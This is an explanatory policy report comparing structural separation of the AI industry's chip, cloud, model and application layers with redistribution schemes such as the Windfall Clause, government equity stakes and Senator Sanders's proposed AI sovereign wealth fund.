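# Structural Separation and After-the-Fact Redistribution as Answers to Concentrated AI Power

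## The two approaches and the problem they address

Structural separation and after-the-fact redistribution are two policy responses to concentrated power in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, where a handful of companies own most of the computing capacity, build the strongest models and run the most popular products. Structural separation bars a company in one layer of an industry from owning a business in another layer. After-the-fact redistribution leaves companies whole and shares their gains, once made, with the public through taxes, public funds or cash payments. Both ideas predate AI. Regulators have split telephone and energy companies by layer, and governments have taxed windfall profits and paid dividends from oil money.

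### One product, four layers

Researchers describe the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, illustrates the stack with ChatGPT. A person types a question into ChatGPT, the application, which passes it to one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine the answer. OpenAI trained these models largely on NVIDIA chips, housed in data centres that Microsoft runs and rents out as a cloud service. The chips and data centres together are called "compute". A single question therefore depends on three companies, and OpenAI owns both the model and the application.

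OpenAI also sells access to its models separately from ChatGPT. Outside developers pay to send requests to a GPT model and build their own applications around the answers. These developers are OpenAI's customers, but they also compete with it if their products do something ChatGPT does.

Owning two or more layers is vertical integration, and some companies are much more integrated than OpenAI. Google designs chips, rents out cloud capacity, builds the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. Amazon and Microsoft also have a business in every layer, although their in-house model labs appear much less advanced than Google's, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Investments link the remaining companies. Microsoft and NVIDIA have put billions into OpenAI, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have done the same with Anthropic, the developer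 of the Claude models. Anyone drafting a separation rule therefore has to decide early whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

### How concentrated each layer is

Profit is the clearest sign of concentration in chips. For the three months to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8%, and its operating income was $77.5 billion. Customers rarely pay margins like that when they have a good substitute. Some of the existing substitutes come from integrated companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designs itself. A rule that kept cloud companies out of chip design would force Google to separate its chip business, and it is far from obvious that the business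 would compete with NVIDIA as well on its own.

Three companies lead the cloud layer. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). A year earlier the shares were 29%, 20% and 13%, so the three companies' combined share fell only from 62% to 61%. SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, as did Anthropic with 2%.

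Those figures cover all cloud infrastructure, much of it unrelated to AI. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's tracked capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million NVIDIA H100 chips in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, with wide margins of error. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs, so owning compute is not the same as controlling frontier AI development. Google and Meta, for instance, use much of theirs to choose which advertisements and content to show.

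The best available market shares at the model layer are for 2025. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, whose analysis Ramzanali and Rajan use, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had half at the end of 2023, so the lead has moved from one company to another, but within a very small group.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, attribute concentration to the costs of training and running models. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question with it costs very little, so the average cost per answer falls as the number of users grows, and the largest seller can undercut everyone else. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek expected one only at the frontier, and thought competition among models a little behind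 it would be intense.

Much of that competition now comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, while developers of closed models keep theirs private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between them in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index built to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka's method leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the real gap may be longer.

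Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and puts the best open model in September 2026 three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A lag this short limits how long a leader can charge a premium for any given ability. It has less effect on the chip and cloud layers beneath the models, because running a large model still takes a great many chips, which most users will have to rent.

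Unlike the other layers, the application layer is crowded. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, but new companies keep entering. About half the startups in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, a well-known startup investor, were building AI applications, most of them on another company's model. The dependence of many application companies on a few model developers is the main reason people worry about companies that own both models and applications.

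### Three things "concentrated power" can mean

Complaints about concentrated AI power run together at least three different things, and the two approaches make much more sense once they are apart.

One part of the problem is income. NVIDIA's $77.5 billion in a quarter goes to its shareholders, and eight large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 index of American shares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). People who own no shares get none of this directly.

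Concentrated AI power also includes control over decisions about what to train, how much to test it, and when to release it. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users, after giving research the larger share in 2024. That choice was up to the company's management, and it affects how fast the technology advances for everyone.

The last is the ability to keep others out. Windsurf, a startup, sold a coding tool that ran on an Anthropic model by default. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access. Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help their chief competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic had a further incentive because it sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Economists call it foreclosure when an integrated company denies rivals an input they need or supplies it on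 worse terms.

The same company does not always have all three. NVIDIA has an enormous income but does not run a leading chatbot. Anthropic could cut off a customer even though, as Ramzanali and Rajan note, developers like it were posting net losses in the billions.

Structural separation targets dominant firms' power to exclude others. It may also lower their incomes if new entrants bring prices down, but only where high profits depend on owning several layers. NVIDIA's margin comes from a single layer and would probably survive. Redistribution targets income and leaves the power to exclude unchanged. If a public fund had owned part of Anthropic in 2025, the public would have shared in whatever Anthropic gained from cutting off Windsurf, but Windsurf would still have lost access to the model. Neither approach deals well with control over decisions. Separation spreads decisions over more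 owners, but each still decides alone within a layer, and a tax or dividend does not change who decides.

### Structural separation and its neighbours

Several other remedies resemble structural separation closely enough that people use the names loosely. The Windsurf case helps to tell them apart.

If a law had barred model developers from owning applications, Anthropic could not have owned Claude Code and OpenAI could not have bought Windsurf, so both reasons for the cut-off would have disappeared. The law would not have required Anthropic to sell to Windsurf, but it would have changed Anthropic's incentives. The idea is that a company with no application of its own has every reason to sell its model to as many applications as it can.

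Functional separation lets one owner keep both businesses but requires separate management and accounts. Claude Code would then have dealt with Anthropic's model division much as an outside customer does. Anthropic's shareholders would still have gained from every programmer who left Windsurf for Claude Code, so the owner still has a motive to foreclose rivals, and a regulator has to keep watching for foreclosure.

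An access rule requires a company to serve all customers, including rivals, on equal terms, without changing its ownership or management. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would bar a model developer from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality among similar customers, and would count the developer's own products as customers. Such a rule would have applied directly to the cut-off, and it is the easiest of these remedies to adopt. It would be hard to enforce, though, because a developer could answer a rival's requests slightly more slowly instead of closing its account, and the slowdown would be difficult to detect and even harder to prove.

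A horizontal breakup instead splits one company into several that compete in the same layer. Two successors to Anthropic would each have sold a model, and Windsurf could have switched from one to the other, but either successor could still have owned a coding tool. Given the cost structure that Vipra and Korinek describe, this remedy is expensive at the frontier because each successor would need to pay for its own training runs. Separating models from applications does not duplicate those training costs.

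### Redistribution, predistribution and a case in between

After-the-fact redistribution takes several forms. A government can tax profits and either spend the proceeds or pay them out as cash. It can also impose an equity levy, a tax that companies pay in their own shares, and place the shares in a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. Companies can commit in advance, through a windfall clause, to give away part of their profits if those become extremely large. All of these assume that the market runs first, under its existing rules and owners, and that the gains are shared afterwards.

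The alternative is called predistribution, a term the political scientist Jacob Hacker popularised in 2011. It means changing ownership or market rules so that gains are spread more evenly before any tax. In *The Predistribution Solution*, Vogel and Malhotra (2025) write that predistribution determines a person's income before taxes and transfers, while redistribution takes that income as given and then moves resources around. They also cite the economists Olivier Blanchard and Dani Rodrik, who sort policies by the stage at which they act. Public education acts before production and market regulation acts during it, while redistribution, such as social transfers, acts only after it.

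Under this scheme, structural separation is a form of predistribution. Vogel and Malhotra list tougher antitrust enforcement against large technology companies among their predistributive policies, along with labour law and corporate governance. But predistribution is much broader than separation, so someone can favour strong unions or worker seats on company boards without wanting to break up companies.

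Vogel and Malhotra concede that policies seldom fall into just one category. A labour law that strengthens workers also raises their wages. A progressive tax moves money and can also strengthen low-paid workers' bargaining position. They still find the distinction useful for asking which effects a given policy has, and that seems the right way to use it.

The hardest AI case to classify is an equity levy that comes with voting rights. The leading example is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would move half the equity of certain AI companies into a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats. Without the votes, such a levy would be plain redistribution, since the state would take part of the value the companies had already built up and leave the same people running them. The votes also change who governs the companies from then on. The public would receive future dividends as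 an owner rather than through taxes, and the fund's directors would have a say in what the companies train and when they release it. This is the only instrument discussed here that directly targets control over decisions.

The levy is not a separation either. A company that paid it would keep every layer it had, along with its motive to foreclose, unless the fund's directors voted to stop it. A fund that held half of several rival developers would also gain little when one of them took customers from another. That might calm a reckless contest or merely weaken competition, and it is hard to say in advance which. The two parts of such a levy are best judged separately, the money as redistribution and the votes as a change of ownership.

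### Four tests

Any comparison of the two approaches has to establish how each affects prices and innovation. Separation should prevent foreclosure and so let more companies enter, but it can raise final prices through a double mark-up, in which two separate companies in a supply chain each add a profit margin. Redistribution leaves the supply chain alone, but investors who expect to give up part of their gains may invest less.

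Racing, which means cutting safety work or testing to reach a capability before rivals do, is the test most specific to AI. Vipra and Korinek pointed out in 2023 that competitive pressure can push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a concentrated market might handle the dangers better than a crowded one. If so, a policy that brings in more competitors could make things worse. Redistribution might reduce racing by shrinking the prize, but only if the prize is what drives the race.

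The two approaches can also be judged on safety oversight, meaning how well regulators and outside testers can see what a company is doing and stop it. Fewer companies are easier to inspect, but Vipra and Korinek warn that concentration also leads to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Structural separation complicates oversight by dividing responsibility for one product among several companies, which can blame one another. A public fund creates a conflict of interest because the government profits from the companies it polices.

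The remaining test is political durability, or how well a policy survives later governments, lobbying and changes in the market. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge a compulsory transfer of shares as unconstitutional. A market crash could threaten both approaches. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals in a downturn unless regulators act first. That would put a separation rule under pressure just when the newly independent companies were least able to stand alone. A crash would also cut the value of a fund full of AI shares, and with it the dividend that gives voters a reason to defend the fund.

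## Proposals to separate compute, models and applications

The main American proposals for separating the AI industry draw the line in roughly the same place, between cloud companies and the businesses that build on them. They differ over which products fall on each side, how large a stake counts as ownership, and what else a company would have to give up. Depending on those details, Amazon would lose either a side business or its largest source of profit. Congress has adopted none of these proposals.

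### The case for rules set in advance

American regulators can already sue a company that abuses its dominance, so supporters of separation have to explain why lawsuits are not enough. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm is done.

Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. They argue that the products change quickly but the supply chain beneath them is fairly stable, and that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics. Two years later, their claim about stability looks right for the cloud layer, where the three companies they named still lead, but weaker for models, where OpenAI has lost its lead in business spending.

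They take structural separation from the American law of networks, platforms and utilities, along with other tools such as equal treatment of customers, price regulation and interoperability rules, which require rival systems to work together. They also favour public options, which are services the government provides itself, and expect open-source models to be only an imperfect substitute for other competition.

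They also argue that a concentrated AI industry can concentrate wealth in a small number of executives and shareholders. As in the general case for predistribution, they therefore expect market rules to reduce inequality as well as protect rivals.

Separating models from applications is also harder than a four-layer diagram suggests. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the model layer into data, the models themselves and the means of access. Developers can download a model from a hub or use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model they cannot download. The API is plainly part of the model business, and Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access through it. A separation rule that let one company own both an API and an application competing with the API's customers would not prevent that kind of foreclosure.

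### A line through the cloud business

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes a sample bill that would separate infrastructure and platform services from AI models, AI applications and software services. Infrastructure services rent out servers, storage and networks, while platform services let customers run their own programs without managing the servers. Software services are finished programs that people use over the internet, such as web-based email. Starting twelve months after the bill became law, no company that offered an infrastructure or platform service could own an AI model, AI application or software service business. Companies split up under the bill could not share directors or staff.

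He keeps infrastructure and platform services together because he thinks separating them is not feasible today. They are the most standardised parts of the cloud, and everything on the other side of the split depends on them.

Ramzanali's evidence for a conflict of interest comes largely from an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The FTC found that cloud companies gave better prices to business partners, especially model developers in which they had invested. It also found that one cloud company put a startup's chip orders behind those of a large AI partner. Ramzanali adds that in August 2025 the built-in version of GPT-5 was available only on Microsoft's cloud and Gemini's only on Google's. That last point is weaker than it looks, because customers willing to accept some inconvenience could run almost any model on any cloud.

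Under the bill, a company would control another if it held 25% of the stock, a right to 25% of the profits or the power to name 25% of the directors. A smaller stake would still count if it brought access to competitively sensitive information or any ability to affect strategic decisions. When Ramzanali wrote, Microsoft's investment of nearly $14 billion in OpenAI gave it a claim to 49% of future profits up to a cap, well over the threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent, had 14% of Anthropic, so its stake would count only if it brought that kind of access or influence. The FTC found that the big cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic included information sharing as well as equity, so Alphabet might well have had to sell.

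The ban covers any business that makes a model available to customers, even if another company built it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells access to other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. A separated AWS could still rent Anthropic the servers that run Claude, but it could not sell its own customers access to Claude.

The ban also covers any business that "utilizes" an AI model, an AI application or a software service. Ramzanali's exception lets a cloud company use AI to improve its own operations but does not mention software services. Read literally, the ban would make it illegal for a cloud company to run its payroll on another company's online software. This is surely a drafting error and easy to fix, but it shows why a separation rule has to be written out in more detail than a single sentence allows.

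The bill sets no minimum size, because Ramzanali thinks small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. It also exempts private clouds, meaning computing that a company runs only for itself. Meta, which builds data centres for its own models and applications, would not have to sell anything. A developer that could afford to build its own data centres could therefore integrate as much as it liked, unless it rented out spare capacity to help pay for them. Ramzanali acknowledges that the exemption leaves this kind of integration in place, but accepts it because companies of all sizes still run their own computers and a rule that covered them all would be hard to administer.

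Ramzanali also pairs separation with an access rule for the cloud, since a cloud company that owns no developer can still favour a large customer. The rule would require public prices and ban volume discounts, fees for moving data out, and the free credits that cloud companies give to startups. He sees the credits as a way to lock customers in when they are making long-term choices. The credits also give free computing to startups with little money, some of which would miss them.

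### A list of possible splits

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several options for policymakers. One would bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Another would require the big technology companies to divest their cloud businesses entirely. Under the first, Amazon could keep AWS if it gave up its models. Under the second, Amazon would lose AWS, but the new company might be free to build models of its own.

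Another option would keep model companies out of other AI markets, which would separate ChatGPT from OpenAI's models and Claude Code from Anthropic's. The institute also suggests barring chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would cover NVIDIA's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. It lists possible bans on private-equity firms owning power companies and on big technology companies owning "energy companies and data centers". It is unclear whether the latter would ban owning either or only both together. If it means either, Google could not own the data centers that run its search engine.

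### Jayapal's charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat who represents most of Seattle, released a much broader plan on 1 October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework for legislation and not yet a bill. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), a release from her office, proposes that every AI company should need a federal charter to do business in the United States. The charter's terms would combine those of a national bank with the testing required for nuclear materials. The government would shut down companies that refused the terms or broke them.

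*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a proposal under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. Each board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These terms directly address control over decisions, which a separation rule alone does not.

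Under Jayapal's proposal, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Her stated aim is to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, so "infrastructure" seems to mean chips and cloud, and "AI systems" models and applications. On that reading, the rule covers chips, which Ramzanali's bill leaves out. Google would have to choose between designing chips and running a cloud, and building Gemini.

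On 1 December an interviewer asked Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, whether AWS would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). The title refers to the law that separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929.

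The framework could require Amazon to do more than sell its models. A chartered company could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in retail, banking, pharmaceuticals and some other sectors. Cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals would also be illegal. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", and the effect on Amazon depends largely on that definition. If cloud companies need a charter, Amazon could not own both AWS and its retail business, even after selling all its models. If only the makers of AI systems need one, Amazon could sell its models and carry on much as before.

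Jayapal's plan also includes redistribution, and in her release she promises to use gains from "monopoly data" to fund direct payouts to all Americans. In an opinion piece, The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she calls the funding source a Monopoly Data Tax on what companies earned by tracking people's locations, searches and shopping. The tax would therefore fall on earnings from surveillance, and only indirectly on AI. The same framework would ban much of that surveillance, so if the ban worked, revenue for the payouts would shrink. Past profits could still fund a single payment, but yearly payments would need another source.

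Senator Sanders's fund bill combines the two approaches in a different order, with separation first. Under the text from his office, a company that must separate out its AI business pays no share levy until the separation is complete, and then only the separated business pays it.

### What each company would have to sell

The table applies each line to four integrated companies and to a developer, such as Anthropic, that began with only models. Where the table lists alternatives, the company could choose which side to keep.

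| Company | Ramzanali's bill | Jayapal's framework | AI Now Institute's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS, or its models, AI products and online software | AWS or its AI systems; also its shops, if the side it keeps needs a charter | AWS or its models; AWS in any case under the full divestment |
| Google | Google Cloud, or Gemini, Gmail and its other online software | Its cloud and chips, or its AI systems; also Search and probably YouTube, if the side it keeps needs a charter | Google Cloud or Gemini; Google Cloud in any case under the full divestment |
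| Microsoft | Azure, or its models, Copilot and the online version of Office | Azure or its AI systems; also Bing and LinkedIn, if the side it keeps needs a charter | Azure or its models; Azure in any case under the full divestment |
| NVIDIA | Its cloud service, or any models and online software it offers | Any AI systems of its own, and its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Its stakes in model developers |
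| Stand-alone developer | Nothing, unless part of its service counts as cloud | Any data centres, and any stakes in cloud companies | Its applications |

Amazon would probably keep its cloud division and sell its models, because AWS brought in about 60% of the company's operating income in the year to March 2025. Microsoft would face a much harder choice under Ramzanali's bill, because Office and Azure are both central to its business. Each of the three cloud divisions already reports its revenue separately, and two have their own chief executives, so the accounting at least would be manageable.

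NVIDIA would lose little under any of the proposed separations. It would keep its chip business, and the cloud service and investments it might have to sell matter much less to it.

A stand-alone developer is at less risk, but Ramzanali's bill could still cover it. The bill defines a platform service as one that lets customers run their own applications on the provider's systems. Answering requests through an API would not meet that definition, but hosting customers' AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might. Synergy Research Group already counts Anthropic among the ten largest companies in the cloud market, so a regulator could plausibly argue that such hosting qualifies.

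The last row also shows that the two most detailed plans would have done little for Windsurf, because both let one company own models and applications. Only the AI Now Institute's ban on model companies entering other AI markets would have split Claude Code from Anthropic. Separating cloud companies from model companies might have helped Windsurf in another way. OpenAI's $3 billion purchase of Windsurf never closed, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. Without Microsoft's involvement in OpenAI, that worry might not have arisen.

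### An access rule for models

Ramzanali and Rajan, one of whom wrote the cloud bill, propose their neutrality rule for the model layer instead of a separation. Their draft law bans unreasonable discrimination in general, lists specific forbidden practices and requires developers to publish information. Developers could still charge more for faster or better service, as long as the tiers did not become a way to discriminate. They could also refuse customers who break the law, commit fraud, threaten security or serve an adversary's AI programme.

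The neutrality rule suits this layer, in their view, because developers' conflicts of interest as suppliers cause the harm, and those conflicts take many forms besides owning a rival product. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, a legal tool that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal startups. The rule would cover that relationship without forcing anyone to sell anything. It would also leave intact products such as ChatGPT, whose model and application come from the same company. Separation would split those products, and I suspect few of their users would welcome that.

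The neutrality rule would apply to every developer that sells access to a closed model, whereas an earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have required the FTC and the Justice Department to designate each platform before its ban on self-preferencing applied. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to the other routes they consider. The FTC could write a rule under its existing powers, but the companies would certainly sue. A court could order neutrality in an antitrust case, but only for one developer at a time. Developers could adopt neutrality voluntarily, but Ramzanali and Rajan doubt they would without pressure.

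They write that the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. They are probably right about this case, because Anthropic's executives were open about their motive. But a company spokesperson gave a different reason, that Anthropic was prioritising its limited capacity for lasting partnerships. The next company to cut off a rival will presumably cite only capacity. Since a developer short of chips does have to turn some customers away, a regulator would have to work out whether it had chosen them for honest reasons.

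### Objections and answers

Barnett (2026), a critic of this kind of intervention, argues that partnerships between cloud companies and model developers are an efficient division of labour. This is a strong argument, because a developer needs enormous amounts of compute long before it has much revenue, while a cloud company has data centres and cash but often no leading model. Exchanging equity for money and computing credits solves both problems. OpenAI and Anthropic became serious rivals to Google through such deals, and a strict ownership ban in 2019 might have left the market with fewer strong developers.

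Advocates of separation answer that the partnerships involved much more than finance. Microsoft was the only cloud provider for OpenAI's model development for several years, and Ramzanali and Rajan think this let it extract favourable terms from a company that was then much weaker. Startups that waited for chips while a large partner got them were also harmed. Both sides can be right, because equity finance helped the developers that received it, while exclusivity and preferential supply hurt those that did not. This is a reason to prefer rules against exclusive deals and preferential supply to a ban on investment, at least while developers still need the money.

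The industry's other defence is that competition is already strong. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the argument, from a podcast by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that no leader can exploit its customers for long because a competitor may release a better model at any time. They reply that such a market can still be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for the few months after a major release. They add that short leads can compound into lasting control, and that the turnover might end altogether if models can improve themselves better than people can.

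So far the evidence on this point favors the industry. OpenAI's early lead did not compound, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The worry about self-improving models concerns the future, so market shares from 2025 cannot settle it. But all of this evidence is about models, while Ramzanali's bill and Jayapal's framework would require separation at the cloud layer, where the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google fell by only one percentage point in a year. Strong competition among models is a good reason for caution about ownership rules at the model layer. It is a much weaker reason to let those three companies own the computers that competing models run on.

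Ramzanali also addresses shareholders, who might see a forced sale as a penalty. They would receive shares or cash for the business, and he cites investors and former executives who think the cloud divisions would be worth more alone. Customers who compete with Amazon's retail business might be more willing to rent from an independent AWS. But Amazon could have spun off AWS at any time and has chosen not to. Either its managers value size for its own sake, or they believe that owning both businesses is worth more than the market would pay for them separately.

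## Proposals to share AI gains with the public

If a law forced Amazon to sell AWS, the business would have new owners, but Amazon's shareholders would still have the money from the sale. Proposals to share AI gains would give the public some of those gains and leave the companies mostly intact. They differ on whether companies must take part and whether the public should receive a share of profits or of ownership. Senator Sanders's bill goes furthest on both points and also contains a separation rule.

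### The Windfall Clause

The oldest of these proposals is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). It suggested that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reached about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Because the threshold is a share of world output, ordinary growth and inflation cannot trigger the donations.

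Payments would rise in brackets, like an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these brackets only as an illustration.

In the worked example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits.

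When O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached even the 1% bracket. NVIDIA's now do too. At the rate of its latest quarter, its operating income is about $310 billion a year, and the bracket starts at 0.1% of world output, or around $120 billion. If NVIDIA had signed, it would owe 1% of the difference, roughly $1.9 billion, or about 0.6% of its profit. The 20% rate would begin only at about $1.2 trillion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues kept the early payments low so that signatories would get used to paying, and recipients to spending, while the sums were small.

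Company directors have to act in the company's interest, which makes a promise to give away billions look legally doubtful. Supporters reply that courts judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time, and a promise that will probably never come due costs very little. A shorter version of the proposal, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. Nobody could have justified a salary that large in 2005, but the options were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them.

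This argument for promising to share a windfall gets weaker as AI companies grow. The promise becomes more expensive and harder for directors to defend as a windfall looks more likely, so the best time to sign was probably several years ago.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall, but a tax needs a political majority, while a windfall clause needs only the agreement of individual companies. The clause's most distinctive advantage is that it could also send money abroad. AI may put people out of work everywhere, but the American plans that followed would pay only Americans.

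### What OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested

The idea of a national fund got much more attention after OpenAI released the 13-page paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) in April. The paper proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. It also covers taxes on robots and a four-day week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

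Anthropic has been more guarded. Its earlier list of economic ideas included sovereign wealth funds, but only for the fastest-moving scenario, with dramatic job losses, and it said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, prioritizes better unemployment insurance in a milder scenario. It says the government would need new ways to raise and share revenue only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and that these "might include" basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing. Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

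The opening findings of Sanders's bill nevertheless list Anthropic among the industry supporters of a fund and state that the company "has proposed" one. This is a generous reading, because Anthropic treats a fund as a possible response to an emergency, while OpenAI wants one as a normal part of economic growth. Waiting for an emergency is also the opposite of the Windfall Clause's approach, in which companies commit early because nobody yet knows which of them will win.

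### The White House talks

According to Quartz, Altman took the idea of sharing equity to Donald Trump in early 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's paper. By June 2026 senior officials were discussing government stakes in several AI companies, but they disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to seed Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children and would give adults nothing directly.

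At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares, in an arrangement that other leading AI companies would join. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Divided equally, that is about $125 for each American. If a fund held the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each person would get about $6 a year. Other companies would have to contribute for the payments to be noticeable, but Quartz reported in June that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

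Altman says he made the offer because the public should share in the gains, but others suspect different motives. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, senior fellow Sebastian Mallaby guesses that OpenAI wants to show investors, ahead of its stock market listing, that the government is on its side. Prospect suggests that 5% would be a low price for protection against regulation.

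Mallaby's guess at least has a precedent. The government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Mallaby cites a *New York Times* report that Lutnick then called other technology leaders, including Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's share price has roughly quadrupled since the deal.

It is also unclear what law would allow such a stake. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 30 announced federal investments in companies, worth $26.7 billion, and no single law covers them all. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that the government needs permission from Congress to become a part-owner of a listed company. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, writes in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* that Congress would at least have to create an AI fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to use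 the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 28 August that, as of July, no details of the White House discussions were public. No agreement appears to have followed.

### A levy paid in new shares

Sanders would take a stake ten times as large, and companies could not refuse. His plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), came before the U.S. Senate in June 2026. The bill's findings call AI a public resource because its value comes from humanity's books, songs, code and research, and argue that the public should share in wealth from public resources, as Alaskans do with oil. The comparison is loose because Sanders would transfer shares in private companies, whereas Norway built its fund from petroleum revenue and Canada's pension fund invests compulsory contributions from workers and employers. The Hoover Institution identifies this as the fundamental difference.

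The levy would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses. These include AI data centres, the chips and other equipment that go into them, and advanced robotics. They also include developing, distributing or selling any model trained with at least 10^25 calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year. The bill sets no such technical threshold for robotics, so a maker of warehouse robots with enough receipts could owe half its shares without ever having trained a large model. The bill would therefore reach well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that most of the public argument has been about.

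A company would have to pay in newly issued shares, not existing ones. If it had 100 shares outstanding, it would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half of the 200. The company would pay no cash, and existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. The bill would override any company rule that prevented this, including a limit on the number of shares or a requirement that shareholders approve new ones.

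The bill would also give the government shares of every class in proportion, including the special shares with extra votes that some founders use to control their companies. The government would own as many of these special shares as all other holders combined, so a founder could not outvote it.

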